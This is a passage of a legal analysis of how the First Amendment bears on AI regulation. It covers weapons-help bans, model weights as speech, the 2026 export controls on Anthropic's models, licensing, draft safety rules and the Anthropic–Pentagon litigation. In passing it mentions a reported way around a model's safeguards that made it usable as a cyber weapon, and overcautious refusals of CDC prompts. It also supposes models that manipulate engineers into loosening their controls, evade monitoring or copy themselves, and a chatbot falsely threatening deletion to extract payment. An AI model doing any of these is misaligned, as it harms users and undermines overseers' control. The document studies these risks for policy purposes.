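Eugene Volokh, who later co-wrote the paper on users' right to receive AI output, studied this problem in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). He doubts that liability should depend mainly on a publisher's intent. Two manuals with identical words can do identical harm, and jurors would have to guess at each author's motives, perhaps from the author's politics. He tentatively proposes protecting such speech except in three situations:

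- the speaker tells a few people whom the speaker knows to be likely to use the information for crime;
- the information has almost no lawful use;
- the possible harm is extraordinary, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if the information also has lawful uses.

Federal law already contains a version of the first exception. It is a crime to teach someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction knowing that the person intends to use the lesson for a federal crime of violence. Sharing such information with the general public is a crime only if the speaker intends it to be used for violence.

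This scheme is hard to apply to chatbots. A developer offers its chatbot to everyone, as a publisher offers a textbook, but the model generates each answer for one user, who may have just described a plan to kill someone. A human adviser who heard that plan and then helped would clearly know enough to be liable. But perhaps no one at the AI company has read the conversation, and courts have not settled whether the company "knows" what a user typed into its model.

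The company does know that some of its users will seek help committing crimes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that similar general knowledge did not make social-media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack. That decision interpreted a statute, so a legislature could write a stricter rule. But a rule that punished a developer for every harmful answer would face the objection raised in *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case.

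### Expert help for terrorist groups

The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbids knowingly giving designated foreign terrorist groups "material support," which includes training and expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. Six justices held that Congress could forbid even this training.

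Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the law restricted speech based on its content, because it covered advice that conveyed a specific skill but not general knowledge. He therefore required more than intermediate scrutiny, but he deferred to the judgement of Congress and the executive that any help could free up a group's resources for violence or make the group look legitimate.

Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project allowed the government to stop a lawyer from teaching peaceful advocacy to designated terrorist groups, but that doesn't clearly mean it may stop a model from teaching weapon-making. The statute in that case restricted help to particular recipients. The plaintiffs knew whom they were advising, and the law left everyone free to speak independently, even in support of the same groups. A ban on what a model tells the public would not be limited to particular recipients. Chief Justice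 Roberts also relied on the federal government's expertise in national security and foreign affairs, which a state defending its own AI law could not claim to the same degree.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop all publication of an article that the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print. The article, by Howard Morland, explained the principles of the hydrogen bomb, which he had worked out from interviews and unclassified sources. The Atomic Energy Act let the government seek an injunction against revealing restricted nuclear data, whatever its source.

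Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He knew the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But he thought technical details of the bomb added little to public debate, and that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. That September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article.

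No appeals court reviewed the injunction, so it has little value as precedent. But it suggests that some judges will restrain technical speech if the possible harm is great enough. How the case ended is just as relevant to AI, because a ban achieves little once the information is available elsewhere.

### A ban on dangerous answers

Suppose Congress forbade developers to offer the public a model that gives detailed, usable help in making weapons that could kill thousands of people. *Garcia* left open whether a model's output is protected speech. If it isn't, the government could defend the ban fairly easily. If it is, the ban would probably face strict scrutiny because it is content-based.

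A narrow version of the law would have a good chance of surviving. Preventing mass killing is a compelling interest, and Volokh's third exception fits the law closely. The government would still need evidence that a model adds something to what a determined person could find in a library. The law would be more likely to survive if it left general science alone and let developers give approved researchers fuller access. It could also require reasonable safeguards instead of punishing every failure, since users continually find ways around safeguards.

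Computer attacks are harder to regulate this way. A defender needs to understand a software flaw to repair it, so the same answer can protect a hospital or help someone attack it. Most attacks also do far less harm than a plague, so Volokh's third exception would rarely apply. A broad ban on explaining vulnerabilities would silence many security researchers. The government would also have to explain why it could not instead limit the most dangerous features to users whose identity and purpose the developer had verified.

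The government has a simpler case for restricting a model's actions than its explanations. A model that can operate other software could break into a computer itself. A person who breaks into a computer has no free-speech defence merely because they did it by typing words, and a law against letting a model do the same would also regulate conduct.

### When code is speech

A developer can also publish the model itself for others to run on their own computers. The precedents here come from disputes over software.

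In the 1990s, federal rules required a licence to "export" encryption software, and posting it online counted as exporting. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish his encryption program's source code, the version people can read. The Ninth Circuit treated the code as expression because cryptographers used source code to set out and test their ideas, and it held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

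In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which only trained readers understand. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, but that intermediate scrutiny applies to rules aimed at what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied that test to a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It upheld a federal ban on distributing such programs because the ban targeted their ability to unlock films, not anything the code communicated.

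In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a company that publishes digital instructions for printing guns argued that the First Amendment protects all code. New Jersey makes it a crime to give such instructions to unlicensed residents. Writing for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, Judge Krause (2026) concluded that "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use falls outside the First Amendment. She rejected the comparison to a musical score because music is always expressive, whereas a program can perform a task without communicating anything.

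Under her test, a court considers what kind of code is at issue, who uses it to communicate with whom, what it is for, and what, if anything, it expresses. The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did or expressed, and the company had declined a chance to add those details. The court therefore did not decide that gun files can never be speech.

The company has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the courts disagree about when to consider a program's function. The *Junger* court considers it when deciding how strictly to review a law, while the Third Circuit considers it when deciding whether the First Amendment applies at all. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the justices asked New Jersey to respond and that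 the state filed its opposition on 25 November.

### Whether model weights are speech

A trained model consists largely of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

EFF, which fought the encryption rules, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns. Researchers use published weights to repeat one another's experiments and look for hidden flaws, much as Bernstein's colleagues used source code. The argument does not fail just because people cannot read the numbers that make up the weights, since nobody reads the numbers in a digital photograph either. The court in *Corley* presumed that the First Amendment covers even object code, the version written for machines, when programmers share it with one another.

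The opposing argument is that weights are a machine. Training software calculates them, so no person composes them, and most people who download them want to run the model, not study it. The comparison to a photograph is also limited, because a photographer chooses the scene the file displays, whereas nobody chose most of the sentences a model will produce. Being useful to study doesn't make weights speech, since scientists can also learn a great deal by examining an engine.

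The result of Krause's test would probably depend on how the weights are used. A laboratory that publishes weights with a scientific paper so that other researchers can check its results has a reasonable claim to be communicating, but a company that copies the same file to a customer's server to run a booking service has no such claim.

Even if weights are speech, a government would argue for intermediate scrutiny under *Corley* on the ground that it is regulating only what the file does. That argument works well if the concern is that a model can break into computers, but less well if the concern is that it will explain how to make a weapon, because the function the government objects to is then producing words about a particular subject.

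Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. This strengthens the case for acting before release, since a later penalty cannot recall the copies. But a government that restricts one developer's weights must explain what the restriction will achieve if foreign laboratories publish similar ones. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House excluded open models from its framework for new AI systems.

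### The export controls of June 2026

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes that framework as part of a "de facto AI model licensing system." As of mid-October the Trump administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner argues the point at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), which concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only."

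The framework comes from an executive order of 2 June. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before releasing them more widely. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

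Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of why. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

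On 26 June, Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos. Addington (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* that access to Fable returned on 1 July. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) says that Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards, and argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

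The letter's legal basis was doubtful even apart from the First Amendment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but covered every foreigner. Commerce had also said for years that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the underlying code or technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But export rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

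The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this exception reflects First Amendment values. A developer that gives its weights to everyone might therefore have a better defence than one that sells access.

No court resolved these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirms that the suit ended after Anthropic restored international access.

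OpenAI's experience that month raises the separate constitutional question of when a government request becomes coercion. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down an informal system in which a Rhode Island commission sent booksellers lists of books it considered objectionable and hinted at prosecution. A developer relying on that case would have to show that the government had coerced it, but OpenAI said publicly that it was cooperating to reach a wider release.

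### Approval before release

A formal licensing law would remove the doubt about Commerce's authority but not the First Amendment question. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. As of 4 December, the bill was only a proposal.

Supporters can compare approval to the licensing of drugs or aircraft, in which a regulator tests whether a product is dangerous, not what opinions it expresses. Nobody regards drug approval as censorship, although the maker may not sell the drug until officials agree. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the law on unlocking copyrighted works, which bans certain tools but lets officials grant exemptions. It rejected the claim, described in Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), that the law was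 a prior restraint.

A challenger would answer that people use a language model to read and write. Requiring official permission to print was the classic form of censorship the First Amendment was meant to prevent, and a regulator could refuse approval because it disliked a model's answers about politics. The Center for American Progress fears that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release.

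The constitutional analysis should depend largely on why a regulator refuses to allow a model's release. The law looks like product licensing if the regulator tests whether the model can take over a computer network, but more like film censorship if the regulator tests what the model will say, even when the forbidden subject is weapons. A court might treat one statute as both, since an advanced model could fail either kind of test.

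The leading case on how such a system must work is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It required the censor to go to court and prove that a film was unprotected, allowed only a brief restraint in the meantime, and required the court to decide promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission for reasons of their own.

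| Safeguard | The June 2026 letter | What an approval law could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | No published criteria | Named dangers and test results that justify refusal |
| Short, fixed delay | No deadline; lasted nearly three weeks | A set period, after which the developer may release the model |
| Burden on government | Anthropic had to obtain a licence | The regulator must go to court and prove the danger |
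| Prompt court decision | None before the controls ended | Fast review with protection for secret evidence |

If *Freedman* applies, the letter fails every part of this comparison. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that such letters are private and that Commerce has often used them against sales of chip-making equipment to China. Secrecy may be tolerable when a letter restricts a company's machinery shipments, but it is much harder to justify when millions of people lose access to something they read.

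An approval law could meet the deadline. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court let customs officers seize suspected obscene pictures if the government went to court within 14 days and the case ended within 60. A 30-day test of a model would not be far out of line with those limits.

The burden of proof is the harder problem. Drug companies must prove that their products are safe, and a regulator that knows less about a model than its developer does would want developers to do the same. *Freedman* instead puts the burden on the government. Congress might avoid that requirement by basing approval only on what models can do, because *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) excused a content-neutral permit system from the full *Freedman* procedure. The Court still expected such a system to have adequate standards and effective judicial review.

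In a separate dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge called the label "unlawful retaliation" in August. But Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals panel let the Pentagon exclude the company's models from its supply chain. Neither ruling establishes why Commerce acted in June, but clear criteria would have made it easier to tell whether a decision was made for security or as punishment.

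A law could also let developers release models without permission and let officials intervene afterwards. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. An order to stop a chatbot from answering can still be a prior restraint on its future answers, so the department would need standards and court review too. But a slow or hostile official could not block a release simply by doing nothing.

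## How the cases apply to rules meant to keep AI models safe

Alignment is the effort to make an AI model reliably follow human intentions and values, including when it works without supervision. Developers pursue it mainly through training, and add other safeguards. Judge Rita Lin describes Anthropic's in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company trains its Claude models to behave well, runs software that detects harmful use, and makes customers accept a usage policy. A legislature that wanted to make such precautions compulsory might begin with six short rules:

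1. A model must say that it is AI when a user asks.
2. All output must carry a hidden watermark.
3. A model must refuse to give serious help with mass-casualty weapons.
4. A model must not manipulate users or encourage self-harm.
5. A model must be truthful and politically neutral.
6. A developer must test a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it.

These drafts are invented, so the forecasts for them are inferences from decisions about other laws.

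### Rules on conduct and rules on words

The testing rule regulates what a developer does, while the truth rule regulates what its model writes. *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) shows why a state would rather defend a rule on conduct. David O'Brien publicly burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for destroying it. Burning a card defeated Congress's aim of keeping draft records usable, whatever the protester's message. A law that regulates conduct and restricts expression only incidentally has to pass only what is now called intermediate scrutiny.

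A rule requiring developers to protect their models from theft would easily pass this test, if a court thought the First Amendment applied at all. A rule about training is harder to classify. Training is a calculation that adjusts the numbers inside a model, which sounds like an industrial process, but a state might regulate it in order to change what the model writes.

Suppose a state ordered developers to train their models to describe a new tax favourably. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is a better guide to this case than *United States v. O'Brien*, which the state could cite because the Court there refused to strike down an otherwise valid law over Congress's alleged motive of silencing protesters. In *Sorrell*, Vermont pharmacies sold records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies' sales staff used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred the companies from using the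 records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but let others use them for purposes such as research. Vermont called this a regulation of commerce, but six justices disagreed because the law singled out one kind of speaker and one kind of message, and the legislature had complained in its findings that the sales pitches worked against the state's goals.

Vermont regulated an early step, the supply of data, to change what people said later. A training rule adopted to change a model's output does the same, so it should face the same scrutiny as a rule that restricts the output directly. The state could avoid that scrutiny if the output is nobody's speech, a question *Garcia* left open. Even then, a developer could argue that its own choices in training are expressive.

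A training rule about actions is constitutionally safer. A legislature could require developers to train models not to disable monitoring software or copy themselves to other computers. The purpose of such a rule is unrelated to ideas, so *O'Brien* fits it well. Even in *Sorrell*, the Court accepted that a law against racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only," because the law is aimed at hiring and affects the sign only incidentally.

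A legislator can roughly sort proposals by asking whether an inspector could prove a violation without judging what the model says. An inspector could prove missing test records, an unguarded server or a successful break-in this way, but not an unfair answer about immigration. Judges do not use this as a formal test, and it is imperfect because some tests of dangerous knowledge involve reading the model's answers.

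### The AI notice and the watermark

The notice rule is the easiest of the six to defend when a business runs the chatbot. A false answer to a sincere question misleads a customer, and *Zauderer* lets a state require a business to disclose a plain fact to prevent that. But the draft covers every model and every question. A player in a murder-mystery game may ask a suspect played by the model whether he is human, and a truthful answer would spoil the scene. A campaign volunteer who uses a model to answer voters could argue that the notice alters political speech, which would trigger strict scrutiny under *Riley*. The state can reply that the duty arises only when somebody asks. That argument is good for customer service but weak for fiction and politics.

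A better draft would read, "A business that offers a chatbot to consumers must not let it deny being AI when a user sincerely asks." This forbids a deception instead of requiring specific wording. A question asked within a game that the user chose to play would rarely count as sincere.

The watermark rule burdens each piece of output less but applies to much more output, including private letters and computer code. For images, the state would rely on the country-of-origin case, *American Meat Institute*, while a challenger in California would rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

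The state would do better to require companies that offer image, audio or video generators to embed, where feasible, a mark showing only that AI made the file and which system made it. The rule would not cover text, and the mark would not include any identifier that could expose an anonymous author. It is still uncertain whether this rule would survive a constitutional challenge, because no court has decided whether such a mark is the developer's speech or the user's.

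### Help with weapons

The weapons rule restricts output by subject, so it would face strict scrutiny if a court treated the output as speech. The nearest precedent is *Humanitarian Law Project*, which upheld a ban on giving expert help to terrorist groups, although that ban did not restrict what anyone told the general public.

Both sides could use developers' voluntary safeguards as evidence. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic already stops Claude from performing tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The state could cite this to show that the duty is feasible. A challenger would say it shows that the law is unnecessary, and the state would reply that a company can drop a voluntary safeguard at any time.

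The challenger also has evidence that refusals affect legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A university laboratory might not get the same attention. If a statute penalised developers only for refusing too little, they would have reason to refuse more. The phrase "serious help" is also vague enough to make a cautious company block ordinary chemistry questions.

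A redraft could require "reasonable measures to prevent public models from giving detailed, usable instructions for making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons," and allow wider access for vetted researchers. If there is evidence that models provide information beyond what is in published sources, the redraft has a fair chance of surviving even strict scrutiny.

### Manipulation and self-harm

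*Sorrell* is a serious obstacle to a ban on manipulation by AI models. Vermont objected to sales pitches partly because they worked, and the Court held that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. The word "manipulation" is also probably too vague for a statute with penalties. For example, people will disagree about whether a model is manipulating a smoker if it puts emotional pressure on her to quit by appealing to her love for her children.

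The state can, however, suppress misleading commercial speech, such as a companion chatbot falsely telling a lonely user that it will be deleted unless he renews his subscription. A narrower rule could forbid companies from using a chatbot's false statements to obtain money or personal data.

The self-harm half should say "assist" instead of "encourage", because under *Melchert-Dinkel* a state may punish assisting suicide but not encouraging it. A redraft should require reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from giving a suicidal user instructions or other direct assistance. It should also require a crisis procedure like those in New York and California.

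The narrower rules don't cover a risk that matters for alignment, which is that a capable model might persuade an engineer to loosen its controls without telling her anything false. A legislature can address that risk by regulating conduct, for instance by requiring two people to approve any change to a model's permissions. Such a requirement would protect a laboratory better than it would protect an isolated user whose AI companion makes him dependent through flattery, without lying.

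### Tests before release

Running a test is conduct, and the state requires it for the same reason it requires tests of lifts and aircraft engines, so *O'Brien* is the nearest precedent. A court might not apply First Amendment scrutiny if the developer doesn't have to publish anything.

The opposing precedent is *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against requiring child-safety assessments, which also did not have to be public. A rule about "dangerous behaviour" would invite the same objection if the developer had to decide which of a model's opinions are harmful. A developer could also call the rule a prior restraint if officials had to approve the results before release.

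The state can answer that testing whether a model breaks into a computer does not require an opinion about anyone's speech. Its draft should require only tests of that kind: "Before releasing a model above a stated level of capability, a developer must test whether it can carry out cyberattacks, evade monitoring or copy itself without permission, and must keep the results." The statute could include questions about weapons if the developer has to record the score but not predict a catastrophe. This distinction between facts and judgements matters because of the climate-disclosure ruling. Inspectors could examine the records, but the developer would not need permission to release the model.

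Under this version, officials would learn what a model can do, but they would not gain the power to stop its release when the results are alarming. A legislature that wanted to give them that power would have to add it separately, with clear criteria and prompt court review.

### Truth and political neutrality

A general legal duty of truthfulness is probably the weakest of the six rules, though it sounds like the most natural one for alignment. In *Alvarez*, the Supreme Court rejected a broad government power to punish falsehood. The law in that case covered only false claims about military medals, while a rule for all model output would let officials police far more subjects. It would also apply to novels, satire and a model's answer to a student who asks for the best case for a discredited theory.

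The Supreme Court addressed neutrality requirements in *Moody*, where it rejected Texas's attempt to correct the balance of opinion on social media. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it had already struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A developer's claim is weaker than a newspaper's if nobody at the company chose the model's words. But users would still have a right to receive ideas, and a state that decides which balance of opinion is acceptable is regulating viewpoint.

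The requirements of truthfulness and balance can also conflict. When a user asks who won the 2020 presidential election, a truthful answer disappoints one side, while an answer that treats both sides' claims equally is misleading. Officials would have to decide which questions have a correct answer and which deserve balance, and those decisions are political.

A state could reply that one model may now answer more questions than any newspaper has readers, so a hidden bias could affect a whole electorate. The concern is real, but in *Tornillo* the Court was not persuaded by a similar argument about concentrated newspaper ownership. A rule about the company's own claims would be easier to defend: "A developer must not make false or misleading claims to customers about its model's accuracy or political balance." The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, and the company chooses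 the standard by making the claim. This rule would not require any developer to build a neutral model.

| Draft rule | Likely test | Nearest precedent | As drafted | Redraft | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Zauderer for businesses | *Zauderer* | Valid for most businesses, not for fiction or politics | Very likely valid | High |
| Watermark | Zauderer or Central Hudson for images; perhaps strict | *American Meat Institute* | Doubtful | Probably valid outside the Ninth Circuit | Low |
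| Weapons | Strict, if output is speech | *Humanitarian Law Project* | Doubtful | More likely valid than not | Low |
| Manipulation and self-harm | Strict, if output is speech | *Sorrell*; *Melchert-Dinkel* | Probably invalid | Probably valid | Moderate |
| Truth and neutrality | Strict | *Alvarez*; *Moody* | Almost certainly invalid | Very likely valid | High |
| Testing | Intermediate or lower | *O'Brien* | Probably valid | Very likely valid | Moderate |

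### Colorado's law and the December 2025 order

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, requires developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. xAI sued the state over the law on 9 April 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports xAI's argument that building a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force the company to change its training data and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to suit the state's views on fairness and race. xAI cites *Moody* and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs.

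Most of the law resembles the hiring example in *Sorrell*. An employer that ranks applicants with software is making a decision about them, and a state may forbid discrimination in that decision even if the software outputs the ranking in words. *303 Creative* is different because the designer would have composed each website herself, while nobody at xAI composes a credit score.

xAI has a better argument about the law's edges. An exemption for chatbots depends on the company having a use policy against discriminatory or harmful content, which links a legal benefit to what the model may write. The law also excludes from its definition of discrimination any use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. xAI can call that a preference for one viewpoint, and viewpoint discrimination is among the claims listed in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado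 AI Act*.

The federal government had criticised the Colorado law before xAI sued. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that the law might force models to produce false results. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs," and told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides such laws. It also created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states.

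An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on whether judges accept the government's arguments. The term "truthful output" is also hard to apply to predictions. A model that predicts who will repay a loan gives an estimate, and an estimate based on past lending can be accurate on average while reproducing past discrimination. The order's argument is stronger for factual answers. If a state required a chatbot to misreport a historical event, the First Amendment objections would be nearly impossible to overcome, even without the order.

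The Justice Department joined xAI's suit two weeks after it began. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first attempt to limit state AI regulation in court. The department's own complaint relies on the Equal Protection Clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

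The court then paused enforcement at the request of both xAI and Colorado, before the law's 30 June start date. It did not decide the First Amendment claim. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that xAI would have 28 days to seek an injunction or amend its complaint once Colorado adopted rules to implement the law or passed a replacement. The rules or a replacement law could change the claims that remain.

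### Why a buyer has more freedom

The federal government has also tried to use its purchasing to make models truthful and neutral. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful when users seek facts and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

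If this were a law for every developer, it would resemble the truth and neutrality draft and would probably fail. It is much easier to defend as a purchasing condition, because an agency that buys a model to answer taxpayers' questions is choosing what to use for its own work, and other customers can still buy something else. The order itself states that government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

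The limit comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress funded private groups to fight HIV and AIDS abroad but required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Six of eight justices struck down that condition. They held that Congress could decide what its money paid for but could not use the money to control what recipients said outside the programme. The condition controlled that outside speech because an organisation cannot hold a belief for federal work and abandon it elsewhere.

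Under that rule, an agency may ask for a neutral model, but it could not require a developer, as a condition of doing business, to give every customer the same model or publicly renounce diversity programmes. But developers often train one model for everyone, so a federal demand about training may change what the public receives. Separate versions, such as the Claude Gov models that Anthropic supplied to national-security agencies, reduce this problem.

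The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, which is less burdensome than retraining the model. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. No court appears to have ruled on the order. A challenge would be strongest if an agency rejected a model because of a lawful opinion its developer had expressed elsewhere.

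### Anthropic's usage limits

Anthropic's litigation concerns the opposite demand, that a developer remove limits from a product it sells to the government. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed Claude to support foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, asked for a term permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February 2026.

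The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco.

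Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. The government claimed the extra latitude it has when dealing with its own employees and contractors. In those cases, courts use the Pickering framework to balance the speaker's rights against the government's need to run its operations. Lin refused to apply it because the officials had done more than end a contract, as a dissatisfied buyer would. They had barred the company from the entire government, tried to cut off its private customers, and publicly made an example of it. She called these acts of "sovereign power, not contractual power," and added that the government would have lost under Pickering too. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. They had accepted its usage limits for two years, and on 24 February Hegseth had even threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude as essential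 to national security.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that exclusion harmed the company. But he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had advocated AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused a term that the Pentagon considered essential.

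The timing cannot settle this disagreement, because Anthropic rejected the term and criticised the government in the same statement. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence, because a failed negotiation could plausibly explain keeping Claude out of military systems, but not why an agency with no role in defence had to stop using it. The decisions are also less contradictory than they look, because the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure under a broader statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as saying it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

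Neither court based its First Amendment ruling on whether Claude's trained refusals are speech. But the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute affects alignment directly, because training a model to refuse certain tasks could make its developer a supply-chain risk. The court held that a supplier can be such a risk if it shapes its product to deny the government some function, even openly and with good motives. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented only on the statute, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, calls the law as now interpreted a potentially coercive tool. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier's control over lawful military uses leaves commanders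 unsure whether the product will work.

Thayer's argument justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon may do. It does not justify interfering with Anthropic's other customers.

Jones Walker, a law firm, reports that Lin made her earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a short stay. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

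### Obstacle or protection

People who want stronger safety laws can argue that speech doctrine gives AI companies a defence that other manufacturers lack. A rule about a car's brakes raises no First Amendment question, but a chatbot's output is words, so almost any rule about its behaviour might. In his dissent in *Sorrell*, Justice Breyer raised the broader concern that judges would use free speech to second-guess ordinary economic regulation. Strict scrutiny also requires evidence of harm. Minnesota could present victims of nudification, but a legislature trying to prevent the first AI-assisted pandemic has no victims to present, and waiting until there are some would defeat the purpose of the law.

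The opposing argument is that whoever controls what models may write can influence what millions of users read, and that officials have already shown interest in doing so. The President called Anthropic a "woke" company while ordering agencies to stop using its technology. A federal neutrality law would let officials who share that view decide which models were neutral, and their successors could use it just as freely to favor the opposite politics. Colorado's critics have the same fear about a state's definition of fairness.

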